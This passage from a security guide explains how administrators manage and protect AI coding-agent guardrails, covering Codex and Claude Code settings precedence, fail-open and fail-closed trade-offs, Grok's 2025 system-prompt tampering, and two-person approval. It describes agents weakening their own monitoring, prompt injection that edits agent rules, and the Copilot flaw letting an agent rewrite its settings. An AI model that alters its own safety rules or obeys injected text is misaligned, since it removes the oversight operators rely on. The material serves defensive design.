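OpenAI's Codex also takes rules from the cloud, device management and a file on the machine, in that order of priority, and OpenAI uses all three for its own staff. But Codex combines them differently. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, it applies that order to each field separately, so a lower source can set any field the higher ones leave unset. If the company in the example used Codex, adding an unrelated rule in the cloud would leave the file's ban on reading secrets in place.

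Codex has its own complications:

- An empty list counts as a value. If the cloud source sets an empty list for some field, the lower sources can't fill that field.
- Administrators can assign cloud rules to groups of users, and only the first matching group applies. Suppose a contractor belongs to one group whose rule restricts file access and a later one whose rule requires approvals. Codex applies the file restriction and ignores the approval requirement, although it would have combined the same two rules if they came from different layers.
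- OpenAI separates "requirements", which users can't override, from "managed defaults", which they can change during a session. An approval rule in the second category is only a starting value.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. In Codex, one setting controls whether commands have network access at all, and another turns on a proxy that limits where they can connect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have unrestricted outbound access if network access is on and the proxy is off. Someone who sees a list of approved domains in the user's configuration could therefore wrongly conclude that access is limited. Requirements set by administrators can start the restricted network even if the user hasn't turned on the proxy.

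OpenAI's field-by-field method makes the mistake in the worked example less likely. Precedence is still complicated, since an administrator who knows how the layers combine could easily guess wrong about the groups. Anyone responsible for several agent products has to work out the policy for each one separately.

### Rules that arrive late

A rule does not take effect everywhere as soon as an administrator saves it. According to Anthropic, the delay in Claude Code depends on where the rule is set. The program fetches console settings at startup and checks for changes every hour. It checks device-management policies at startup and every 30 minutes, and reloads a managed settings file when the file changes.

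If the machines check once an hour at random times, a rule that an administrator restores stays missing for about 30 more minutes on average.

At first launch, the machine has no saved copy of the console's rules. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds to fetch them. Otherwise, or if the five seconds run out, it normally opens the session while the fetch continues, leaving what Anthropic calls "a brief window" before the restrictions take effect. If the fetch fails, the session normally continues without the console's rules, though any rules on the device still apply. A short gap can matter, since the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

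Temporary machines have this problem repeatedly. Many companies run automated jobs in containers or virtual machines that they create for one task and then delete, so every run is a first launch unless the job keeps its saved settings somewhere else. Building a managed settings file into the machine's image avoids the wait, provided that the console doesn't later displace the file, as it does in the worked example.

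On later launches, Claude Code applies its saved copy immediately and fetches a new one in the background. It doesn't apply some saved values, such as proxy addresses and credentials, until the server confirms them, because a bad value could interfere with the fetch that would replace it.

Some changes also need the user's agreement. If the console adds a hook (a script that Claude Code runs at set points), an interactive session shows the user a security dialog before applying the hook. For example, a company might use a hook to record every file an agent edits. The console shows the hook as saved, but recording doesn't start until the user accepts. If the user refuses, Claude Code exits.

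Long sessions can delay a change further. Claude Code reads some settings, including the minimum program version, only when a session starts. If an administrator raises the minimum to get a security fix, older versions will no longer start, but Anthropic notes that sessions already running continue, and one left open for weeks can fall behind the required version.

### Rules that are missing or malformed

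Small differences in how a file is broken can lead to opposite results. Anthropic describes the following behaviour for managed settings files in Claude Code:

| Fault in the file | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The text isn't valid JSON, the format that settings use | Refuses to start, even if another source has a valid policy |
| The file is empty or absent | Continues without it |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other administrator's source has a policy | Starts without the file's rules and records the failure |
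| The file can't be read because of another error, such as a disk fault, and no other administrator's source has a policy | Exits at startup |
| One permission rule is malformed | Skips that rule, warns, and applies the rest |
| A whole deny or ask list is unreadable | Withholds the allow rules until somebody fixes the list |

A missing comma in the managed settings file stops everyone from working, so an administrator will hear about it quickly. But if the administrator restricts access so that only the machine's superuser can read the file, sessions start without its rules. This mistake is easy to make because tight access rights look like good security practice. Claude Code also ignores managed settings left in an older Windows directory, which it stopped reading in version 2.1.75. Anthropic told administrators to move their files.

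The last two rows differ in whether the allow rules stay in force. They are withheld when the deny list is unreadable, which prevents permissions from applying without their exceptions, but not when a single deny rule is malformed.

If Claude Code can't read the value of a setting that has one obviously restrictive option, it applies that option. For example, if an administrator misspells the value of the lock on permission rules, the lock turns on. Anthropic deliberately makes exceptions where the restrictive option would do harm. Claude Code ignores an unreadable minimum version, so that a typo can't stop the whole company from using the tool. It also ignores an unreadable value for the setting that disables all hooks, because turning that setting on would shut down the company's own monitoring scripts.

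The program's version also matters, because the protections for unreadable deny lists and restrictive settings require version 2.1.282 or later. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the program ignores a file that isn't valid JSON and continues with the other sources, but according to the current edition it does not start.

Unattended runs print only a summary of malformed rules to their error output, so somebody has to collect that output. The web console checks new settings against a published format. It warns about errors but still lets the administrator save the settings, because the format can lag behind new releases.

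### Choosing between fail open, fail closed and fail stale

For each rule that fails to load, the agent either continues without it (fail open), stops (fail closed) or uses the last valid copy (fail stale).

Cloudflare reported in 2026 that, after its two outages in late 2025, its systems now use the last good configuration where possible. Where that isn't possible, the company has decided case by case whether reduced service is better than none. If an update to the bot-detection file behind the November outage were unreadable, the system would now reject it and keep the old file. If the old file were also unavailable, the system would fail open and let traffic through.

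That suits a website, but an agent that loses its rules for an hour can do far more harm, because it may do something that nobody can undo.

A rough comparison helps. Let *n* be the number of actions per hour that the missing rule would have blocked or held, *p* the share of them that are harmful, and *L* the average loss from a harmful one. Let *m* be the number of actions per hour that stopping would prevent and *d* the cost of delaying each. Failing open is cheaper only if

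*n* × *p* × *L* < *m* × *d*.

At the support company, the refund rule holds about 4.2 refunds an hour for review. If reviewers normally reject 5% of them, and each rejected refund would have cost $500, failing open costs about $104 an hour. Stopping all the agents would delay about 8,300 actions an hour, which at five cents each would cost about $417. By this measure, the company should let the agents continue.

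But failing closed can apply to only some actions. If only large refunds wait while the agent keeps looking up orders, and each delay costs $2 in customer goodwill, failing closed costs about $8 an hour. It is therefore better to decide whether to fail closed for each type of action than for the whole agent.

Suppose a coding agent does work worth $50 an hour and can delete a database worth $500,000. If it would make that mistake once in 2,000 hours without its rules, failing open costs $250 an hour on average, five times the value of the work. All these figures are invented, and a company will rarely know *p* for a rare disaster, but the comparison shows why a large, irreversible loss can justify stopping even when the mistake is unlikely.

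The calculation also assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker who can stop rules from loading can choose when to do so, and the harmful share of actions will then be much higher than usual. This is a strong reason for rules that protect money or data to fail closed, or at least to have a protected copy on the machine.

A system that fails stale keeps using its last copy of the rules when it can't get the current ones, which avoids most of the disruption of stopping. If the new rules loosen something, using the old ones for another day causes only inconvenience, but an old copy keeps any flaw the new rules were meant to fix. A new machine has no old copy, so the system needs another fallback for it.

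Saved copies may also expire. *Cache cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026) describes a change to Codex's code that makes saved cloud rules expire after one hour. Codex also rejects a copy if its digital signature is wrong or it belongs to another user. The signature is meant to stop only unsophisticated tampering, because a determined user could build a version of Codex without the checks. According to OpenAI, if Codex has no valid copy and can't fetch a new one, it continues without the cloud rules. During an outage, Codex would therefore use outdated rules for up to an hour, and new sessions after that would run without the cloud rules. Administrators should check this on the installed version by disconnecting a test machine for longer than the copy lasts.

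If Claude Code can't fetch the console's rules, by default it uses its saved copy if it has one. Administrators can make it fail closed by turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes it exit at startup unless it has just fetched the rules. Anthropic warns that with this setting on, nobody at the company can start Claude Code if the company's network can't reach Anthropic's server. Login commands still work, because an expired login might have caused the failure.

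This option can't protect a machine's first launch if it is set only in the console, so administrators also need to put it in a device-management policy or a managed file. It has no effect on sessions that don't fetch console settings, and it doesn't end a running session when a later hourly check fails.

| Choice | Main cost | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Actions go ahead without the missing rule | Actions that are harmless or easy to reverse |
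| Fail closed | Work stops, and an outage at the source of the rules becomes an outage for the agents | Payments, deletion and other actions that are hard to reverse |
| Fail stale | Newly fixed gaps stay open until the update arrives | Most rules, if copies have a sensible age limit and something safe happens when they expire |

### Sessions that never read a source

A source can be correct, current and highly ranked and still not reach every agent. Anthropic and other companies sell the same agent through several products, and a policy designed for laptops may not apply elsewhere. In Claude Code's case, coverage looks like this:

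| Type of session | Reads the central console's settings | Reads the device's managed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, code editor or desktop coding tab | Yes, with an eligible login | Yes, but mostly skips them by default if the console has settings |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Cowork on the user's own machine | No | Yes, by default |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine | No | No |
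| Cowork on Anthropic's remote machines | No | No |
| Automated job with a Claude Console API key | Not those of the company's separate claude.ai organisation | Yes, if the job's machine has a managed file |

Cowork is a feature of Claude's desktop app that runs on Claude Code. Its sessions don't fetch settings from the administrator's console, even when employees sign in with a company account. Moving Cowork into a virtual machine for extra isolation also separates it from the policy files on the device. The isolation may well be worth having, but the administrator has to replace the lost rules with controls that work inside the virtual machine.

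In the last row, the rules an agent receives depend on which organisation owns its login. Anthropic treats a company's developer account, which issues API keys, as a separate organisation from its claude.ai business account, so an automated job that uses one of those keys receives none of the business account's rules. The company can fix this by giving the job a login from the business account or by putting a managed settings file on its machine. Sessions that reach the model through another cloud provider also don't fetch rules from Anthropic's console, but a managed settings file or the company's own gateway can apply rules to them.

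A cloud session that works on one repository normally reads the permission rules committed there, but according to Anthropic, a session that opens several repositories in an Anthropic-hosted environment does not. A deny rule that protects a project when it is opened alone can therefore be missing when it is opened with another.

Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a separate program that a developer writes to call the same model. Anthropic calls console settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and recommends stronger protection on company-managed devices. A company that needs a firm limit on what any program can do to its database should set it in the database's own permissions.

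### What guardscope measured

Loading the right rules doesn't help if an action never passes through the enforcement point. To measure this gap, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a web request to a tool, a direct network connection, and a task scheduled for later. It also describes eight designs, ranging from no controls to controls in the operating system kernel.

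For each combination, they first worked out on paper whether the control would check the action. A gateway placed in front of web-based tools checks one of the 15 paths. A permission system inside the agent program checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13, because almost everything a program does to files or the network passes through there. However, the kernel has less information about what an action means. It can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool or conversation was responsible.

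Five paths, including processes that keep running after the tool call ends, escape every design below the kernel. Adding a gateway to an agent's permission system gives the company more information about actions that are already checked, but doesn't close those paths.

The researchers then ran 15 test actions against real controls, including Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. They replayed the same actions each time, without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked.

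In the kernel, Toyoda and colleagues tested a control called ActPlane. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed the rest, including all seven tool calls. This is well below the theoretical coverage because ActPlane monitors only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. If both sets of controls ran together and behaved as they did separately, they would check 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

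A simpler measure also worked. In one design, the environment blocked all direct network access by default. This stopped both direct connections without the need for a rule to evaluate them, and the kernel sensor confirmed that they were stopped.

The researchers tested actions on only four of the 15 paths and derived the results for the other 11 from the designs. They drew up the list with the help of two AI models, and it may not be complete. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, they list Claude Code's file-reading tool as a path that permission systems don't check, but Anthropic documents deny rules for that tool. Those rules check the agent's request to use the tool, while guardscope counts the file operation that follows separately.

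The study also measured only whether a control checked an action, not whether its decision was correct. A gateway that approved every refund would get a perfect score for the refunds that passed through it.

### Confirming the policy by behaviour

Three Claude Code commands help with the earlier steps. `/status` shows the managed source in use and any skipped sources, `/permissions` lists the permission rules in effect, and `claude doctor` reports dropped entries. In the worked example, `/status` would show the console as the managed source and the file as skipped. According to Anthropic, `/status` doesn't show which source supplied each setting, so it can't replace working out the policy.

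Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues checked that the loaded policy was being enforced by sending one action it had to deny. They went ahead only if the control refused the action and the refusal appeared in its log. They did this because a control can be running before it is ready to enforce anything.

Both conditions are useful for ordinary deployments. Suppose the company in the example creates a dummy `.env` file with harmless contents and asks the agent to read it. If the agent doesn't read the file, the deny rule may have worked, but the model may also have declined on its own, and it might not decline next time. A record of the refusal from the enforcement point would show that the rule blocked the request. The tester should also send a similar request that the rules permit, because an agent with a broken file tool would appear to pass every test of a deny rule.

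The company should run the test in every type of session it uses. On a laptop, the dummy file would have revealed the missing deny rule as soon as the console's setting arrived. In an Anthropic-hosted cloud session, the test would have failed even before the administrator used the console, because the managed file never applied there.

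## Limiting changes by employees and stolen administrator accounts

Even a correct record of the effective policy goes out of date as soon as somebody edits a rule, so a company has to decide who can make edits. Ideally, no single account should be able to change a rule alone. Twice in 2025, xAI blamed odd behaviour by its chatbot Grok on system prompt changes made without proper approval.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

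Days after xAI released Grok 3, a user of the social network X asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print the instructions it followed. According to eWeek, they included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

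It is less clear whether anyone reviewed the change. The remark about confirmation suggests that one person could edit the prompt alone. But eWeek also reports that Babuschkin said code reviewers missed the change, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the review before a larger update failed to catch it. Both may be true, if the employee consulted nobody about the idea and reviewers then approved it together with other edits. If xAI didn't require a review, it needed a technical block on unapproved changes, but that block would not have stopped this change if reviewers overlooked the line and approved the update.

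VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could really change the prompt without review. Another user replied that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. The article gives no evidence either way.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because open prompts had let users find the problem. But they found it only because somebody thought to ask. The Decoder points out that the prompt included an instruction for Grok never to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin said this was to keep the text from slipping into ordinary replies.

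### May 2025: a way around the review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern first, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

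xAI responded the next day with a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. The company described an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It was more explicit about review than Babuschkin had been in February: a review process for prompt changes existed, and somebody had "circumvented" it. By the time of the statement xAI had reversed the change, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to:

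- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about what had changed or how it got past the review. Some observers suspected Musk, who had repeatedly amplified the same claims about South Africa, and The Decoder asked whether somebody was deliberately steering Grok in that direction. These suspicions are inferred from motive. Grok's replies blamed a "rogue employee", but they are generated text and no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's apology.

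Both edits added an instruction, and neither is known to have removed a safety rule. The same access would probably have allowed someone to remove one, and a removal could have been much harder to spot. People noticed the May change because the bot talked about South Africa in replies to posts about baseball.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish prompts. In July 2025 it posted an edit to GitHub after Grok 4 had searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, as Willison recorded. In the same month, however, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic replies partly on a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically with each release.

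As of early June 2026, the public copy of xAI's system prompts had not changed since December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the prompts in use stayed the same or xAI stopped publishing changes. xAI is still more open than most of its competitors, since Anthropic is the only other company among the nine in the index that publishes the system prompts of its deployed products.

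Outsiders have even less information about the extra checks xAI promised. On 21 July 2025, two months after the promise, sixteen members of the US Congress asked xAI which checks it had put in place and what testing it did before releasing updates. They requested an answer by 11 August (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). Even lawmakers who had followed the matter did not know what xAI had done to keep its promise.

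The July failure tested the monitoring team. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, restored a set of deprecated instructions, and ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. On one of those days, according to Rosen and colleagues, Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. xAI may have had a team on duty that was slow or lacked the authority to stop the bot, but 16 hours is a poor result for a measure meant to speed up the response.

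According to xAI, the July change was to code that fed instructions to Grok, so a check on who may edit the prompt might not have covered it. Approval requirements need to apply to anything that can change the effective policy, including the program that assembles it.

### Enforcing the review

If a company's handbook requires a colleague to review every prompt change but the release software doesn't check for a review, the rule depends on each employee remembering it and choosing to comply. It has the same weakness as a refund limit that exists only in an agent's system prompt. At Facebook, for example, an engineer released a configuration change that had already failed a trial.

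The support company could enforce its review like this:

1. The author saves a proposed rule in a repository. The author's account has no access to the live settings.
2. An approver reads the proposal and accepts it from a different account. The system stores the approval with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text.
3. The release system recomputes the hash and refuses to continue if the text has changed since the approval, or if the author and approver are the same person.
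4. The live settings accept changes only from the release system.

The fourth step is needed because anyone with access to the live settings could otherwise skip the other three. Without the hash, an author could get a harmless text approved and then alter it. The release system's settings also count as guardrail configuration, because anyone who can switch off its checks without another person's approval can then change any rule the same way.

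The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53. Its control CM-5 requires an organisation to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who can change a system, as quoted in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*. A handbook rule can define, document and approve these restrictions, but it can't enforce them. NIST also offers stricter additions to the control, which Open Security Architecture lists. CM-5(1) requires automated enforcement and automatic records of that enforcement. CM-5(4) requires two-person approval, which NIST calls "dual authorization", for changes to whichever components the organisation chooses.

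NIST includes the basic control, CM-5, in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Only the high-impact baseline adds automated enforcement, and none of them includes dual authorisation. An organisation can therefore meet the baseline for CM-5 while one administrator edits an agent's rules alone. Other controls cover change control as a whole (CM-3), separation of duties (AC-5) and protection of audit records (AU-9).

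### A stolen account has an insider's access

Someone who steals an administrator's account gets all of the administrator's access, because a settings console checks only the credentials, not who is using them. xAI attributed the February change to an employee, and its promise of tighter checks on employees suggests that an employee also made the May change. Neither case is therefore direct evidence about stolen accounts, but a thief could have used the same gaps.

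The two threats differ mainly in what deters them. A well-meaning employee will usually respond to a reminder, and a dishonest one may hesitate if the log will show who made the change. A thief has no reason to worry about the log, because it will show the account owner's name. Controls that rely on accountability are therefore much less useful against a stolen account, but technical limits on what one account can do still work.

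The most important of these limits is requiring different people, each with their own account, to write, approve and release a change, because a thief then needs more than one account. A shared administrator login undermines this, since someone could propose a change from another account and approve it with the shared login, and the log would identify only a team.

Phishing-resistant login makes administrator accounts harder to steal. A passkey or hardware security key works only at the genuine site's address, so a fake sign-in page collects nothing useful. Codes sent to a phone don't have this protection, because a victim can type one into the fake page. Malware can still take over a session after a genuine login, so the console should require the key again whenever someone approves a change that loosens a guardrail.

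Short-lived privileges make a stolen account less useful to a thief. Suppose six administrators at the support company have permanent editing rights. Their accounts can change the rules for a combined 6 × 8,760 = 52,560 account-hours a year. If the company makes 100 rule changes a year and each gives two accounts editing rights for an hour, the total falls to 200 account-hours, or about 0.4% of the original. At any other time, a thief has to request the rights, and the request should go to a colleague who can check with the account's owner.

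Finally, administrators should not be able to edit the log of their own changes. The system can immediately copy each entry to storage that a different team runs, where the administrators' accounts cannot alter or delete anything. The copies preserve evidence of changes but do not prevent them.

### The reach of one Owner in Claude Code

In Claude Code's web console, two roles can edit the managed settings, Owner and Primary Owner. In the procedure Anthropic documents, a single Owner can enter and save settings, which then apply to every user in the organisation. The console doesn't yet support separate settings for groups, so an Owner can't try a change on a few people first. Most changes reach running sessions without a restart.

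Suppose 300 developers have sessions open, and each session checks for new settings once an hour, at a random time. A thief removes a deny rule, and another Owner restores it 20 minutes later. By then, about a third of the sessions, or 100, will have fetched the looser rules, and each keeps them for an hour, until its next check. The 20-minute edit therefore causes about 100 hours of exposure in total, most of it after the rule is restored.

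Claude Code's security dialog, which asks users to approve new hooks, also covers changes such as a new proxy address or weaker sandbox isolation. It doesn't cover permission rules, so users aren't asked to approve the removal of a deny rule. Claude Code can't show the dialog in unattended runs, and it applies the new settings for that run without approval.

The console's audit log records the type of action, the account, the device, and references to the old and new values. The device field can help reveal a thief who signs in from an unfamiliar machine. Companies have to ask Anthropic for access to the log, which is best done before an incident. Claude Code can also run a script whenever someone edits a local settings file, but not when console settings arrive, so any records the script keeps will miss changes made in the console.

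Anthropic advises companies to give the Owner role only to trusted people. A company can do several other things:

- Keep the number of Owners small, and require a security key for each.
- Require a second person to unlock an Owner account for each change, for example through a password vault that needs two people to open.
- Send an alert about every settings change to someone who is not an Owner.
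- Keep the most important limits where an Owner can't remove them.

Database permissions are one such place. In recent versions of Claude Code, the list of blocked tool servers in a device-management policy is another. If a separate team controls that policy, someone who steals an Owner account can't unblock those servers from the console.

### A permission table for the support company

The support company has three support managers, who know what customers need, and three risk managers, who answer for losses. It could divide the work as follows:

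| Account | Propose a rule | Approve a rule | Release a rule | Change who holds a role | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support manager | Yes | No | No | No | Read |
| Risk manager | No | Yes | No | No | Read |
| Release system | No | No | Approved text only | No | Add entries |
| Platform administrator | No | No | No | Propose | Read |
| Security lead | No | No | No | Approve | Read |
| Internal auditor | No | No | No | No | Read, and run the storage |
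| Refund agent (AI) | No | No | No | No | None |

Say a support manager wants to raise the refund limit from $200 to $300. The risk manager sees the old and new values and a note that refunds between those amounts will no longer need a reviewer. If the risk manager accepts, the release system applies the new limit.

A thief with the support manager's account could propose a limit of $2,000, but a risk manager would have to approve it and might well phone the support manager to ask why. A thief with only a risk manager's account couldn't approve a change until someone else proposed one.

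The column for changing roles is the easiest to get wrong. If the platform administrator could assign roles alone, someone who stole that account could create an author and an approver, then use both to approve their own changes. The table therefore requires the security lead's approval for new roles. The platform administrator and the security lead should also both approve changes to the release system, which the platform administrator maintains.

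A rough calculation shows what the division is worth. Suppose each account has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If any of the six managers could change a rule alone, the chance that a thief gets what they need is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%.

Under the table, the thief needs at least one support manager and at least one risk manager:

(1 − 0.98³)² ≈ 0.35%.

That is about 33 times lower. The 2% is invented, and the thefts may not be independent. One successful attack on the company's login system could expose all six accounts at once, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

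### Delay, collusion and routine approval

To keep two-person approval from slowing urgent fixes, the company can let one person tighten a guardrail immediately and have a second person review the change later. If agents are paying fraudulent refunds at 3 a.m., one person can then tighten the rule without waiting for a colleague. Only loosening changes need approval first. The company could put one risk manager on call for those, and break-glass access can cover the rare case in which even that is too slow.

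This arrangement depends on sorting changes correctly, but a change that seems to tighten the rules can also loosen something. Claude Code's lock on permission rules, for example, can do this. The release system should compare the effective policy before and after each change and require a second person's approval whenever the result is unclear. The morning review matters because even a change that only tightens the rules can stop work that customers need.

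Requiring a second person to approve changes makes abuse harder, although two people can still conspire. A dishonest employee has to find a willing partner, and anyone who refuses may report the attempt. Choosing approvers from a different department and rotating them makes ongoing collusion less likely.

Two-person approval offers much less protection against senior management, because an executive who can dismiss both the author and the approver can probably get both signatures. Outsiders suspected Musk of using his authority this way, and no internal approval process at xAI could have settled their suspicions. Publishing the rules, or giving an outside auditor access to the change log, is a better check on executives, though the July gap in xAI's published prompts shows that publication has to be automatic to be reliable.

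Routine sign-off is probably the most serious of these problems, because it can happen without bad intent. An approver who has accepted 50 sensible proposals may not read the next one closely. Reviewers may have had a chance to stop the February change to Grok and missed it.

The earlier calculation can include this. Suppose approvers accept half of all bad proposals without noticing. A thief with a support manager's account then succeeds if they also have a risk manager's account or if the approver isn't paying attention:

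0.0588 × (0.0588 + 0.9412 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1%.

The risk with careless approval is about nine times the 0.35% risk with careful approval, but still well below the 11.4% risk when managers can act alone. Inattentive approvers are therefore a better reason to improve the review than to drop it.

The company can require a separate proposal for each rule change, so that approvers don't miss a single line in a large update. It can keep minor settings out of the process, so that approvers see a few important proposals a week instead of dozens a day. An older edition of NIST's guidance, which STIG Viewer reproduces, requires both people to have enough expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved. A risk manager who can't read the rule language will need the change described in terms of dollars and actions, or their approval will add little.

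## Keeping agents and the files they read from changing the rules

Two-person approval protects a rule only if every edit to the rule requires it. Coding agents edit files, and some products store an agent's permissions in a file the agent can reach, such as the project file where Claude Code saves standing approvals. Unless something stops the agent from writing to that file, it can widen its own permissions.

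An agent can change a safety rule by mistake. If the rule blocks a command, the agent may treat it like any other setting that stands in the way of its task, such as a wrong database address, and change it. OpenAI disclosed in an October 2026 report that its agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work (covered in Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

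An agent can also change its rules because of something it read. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, a code comment or a bug report, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The attacker doesn't need anyone's password. The injected instruction may stop having an effect when the session ends, but a rule it changes stays changed until somebody notices. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that a bad settings file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project.

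### The Copilot vulnerability of August 2025

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that developers use inside editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio. On 12 August 2025, Microsoft published an advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), for a flaw in the two products catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft rated it 7.8 out of 10 ("high") on CVSS, the standard severity scale. An attacker could run code on a developer's machine without having an account there, but the developer had to do something in the application to trigger the attack. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time and thought them less likely than not.

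Microsoft classed the flaw as "command injection" and did not name the missing boundary. *CVE-2025-53773*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to change project files without user approval, including an editor settings file. Copilot therefore lacked a boundary between the files it worked on and the settings that governed its work.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, but its advisory doesn't describe the fix. Microsoft gave more detail about Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a separate editor that also runs Copilot. According to its release notes for 11 September, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent must now ask before editing system folders, files outside the project, or "dotfiles" (files whose names start with a dot, which often hold settings). This approval step restores the boundary that Wiz found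 missing, though the notes don't mention the CVE, so the connection between the two is an inference.

In the same release, Microsoft renamed a setting that approved every agent action automatically and did not carry over the old values, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again and see a warning. Microsoft had seen users turn the setting on without thinking enough about the consequences, and some wrongly believed that another feature required it. The reset inconvenienced people who had chosen the setting deliberately, but it also turned the setting off for those who had enabled it carelessly or by mistake, without anyone having to identify them.

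Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the new approval for edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval can bypass it. Other defaults also depend on this approval. Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* explains that VS Code runs the scripts listed in a project's package file without asking, partly because it protects that file from edits by agents. A team that turns off the approval for edits should therefore also turn off automatic approval for scripts.

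### The reference monitor

Computer security has a general design for protecting rules from the programs they restrict, called a reference monitor. It is an enforcement point with three properties:

- It is tamper-resistant, so the agent can change neither the enforcement point nor the rules it reads.
- The system always consults it, so no route to an action avoids the check.
- It is small enough for people to check it thoroughly for mistakes.

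*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this design to agents. It places the policy and the enforcement point inside the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure, and keeps the model outside. Only a user, administrator or developer with the right authority may set the policy, and text from outside "cannot independently expand permissions". According to Wiz, Copilot could write to the trusted computing base from outside it.

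All three properties are necessary. If an agent can rewrite the rules, an enforcement point that checks every action will apply the rewritten version. If the agent's editing tool can't change the rules but a shell command can, the agent can still change them. And if the enforcement point is a large program with hundreds of interacting settings, nobody can be confident that it has the first two properties.

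The paper also classifies 11 real attacks on agents by the principles they violated. Tamper resistance failed in two of them, and three involved a failure to check every request. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is.

### Putting the rules out of reach

The first step is to store the rules outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works. Claude Code's managed settings file, for instance, goes in a system directory that normally only an administrator can change. But the location alone doesn't protect the file. Anthropic notes that under WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows, an ordinary user can write to that directory.

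Most coding agents run under the developer's own account, so the operating system lets them change whatever the developer can. A company can instead run the agent under a separate operating-system account that can read the rules but not write to them. The operating system will then block changes to the rules, whether they come from the agent's editing tool, a shell command or a script. NVIDIA recommends running the whole development environment, and everything it starts, this way where possible.

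The agent's account must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can override file permissions. Claude Code has a related safeguard. On Linux and macOS, it will not run as the superuser in the mode that skips permission prompts unless it recognises that it is in a sandbox.

A deny rule inside the agent program is weaker because, as NVIDIA explains, the program can inspect a command before it starts but can't see what the resulting process does. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code's file rules cover its built-in tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly.

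Agents that run in a container or virtual machine can get their rules from a read-only mount, which lets them read a directory on the host machine but not change it. The container must also be unable to change its own mounts. NVIDIA warns that many products sandbox only shell commands, not hooks or the startup scripts of tool servers, so a company should check that its sandbox covers those too.

NVIDIA also advises destroying long-lived sandboxes and rebuilding them in a known-good state, for example weekly. If a harmful change gets into a sandbox at a random time, a weekly rebuild removes it after three and a half days on average, even if nobody notices it. The rebuild has to use a clean copy of the rules, and it doesn't help if the bad setting is in the project's repository.

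Signed policy protects copies of the rules that have to travel. At the support company, the release system could sign each approved policy with a secret key that no agent can use. The enforcement point checks the signature before it loads the policy and rejects a copy that has changed since. Two more checks are necessary:

- The enforcement point should refuse a policy older than the last one it used, because an old policy still has a valid signature.
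- It should treat a missing signature like an invalid one. For refunds, that should mean holding the payment.

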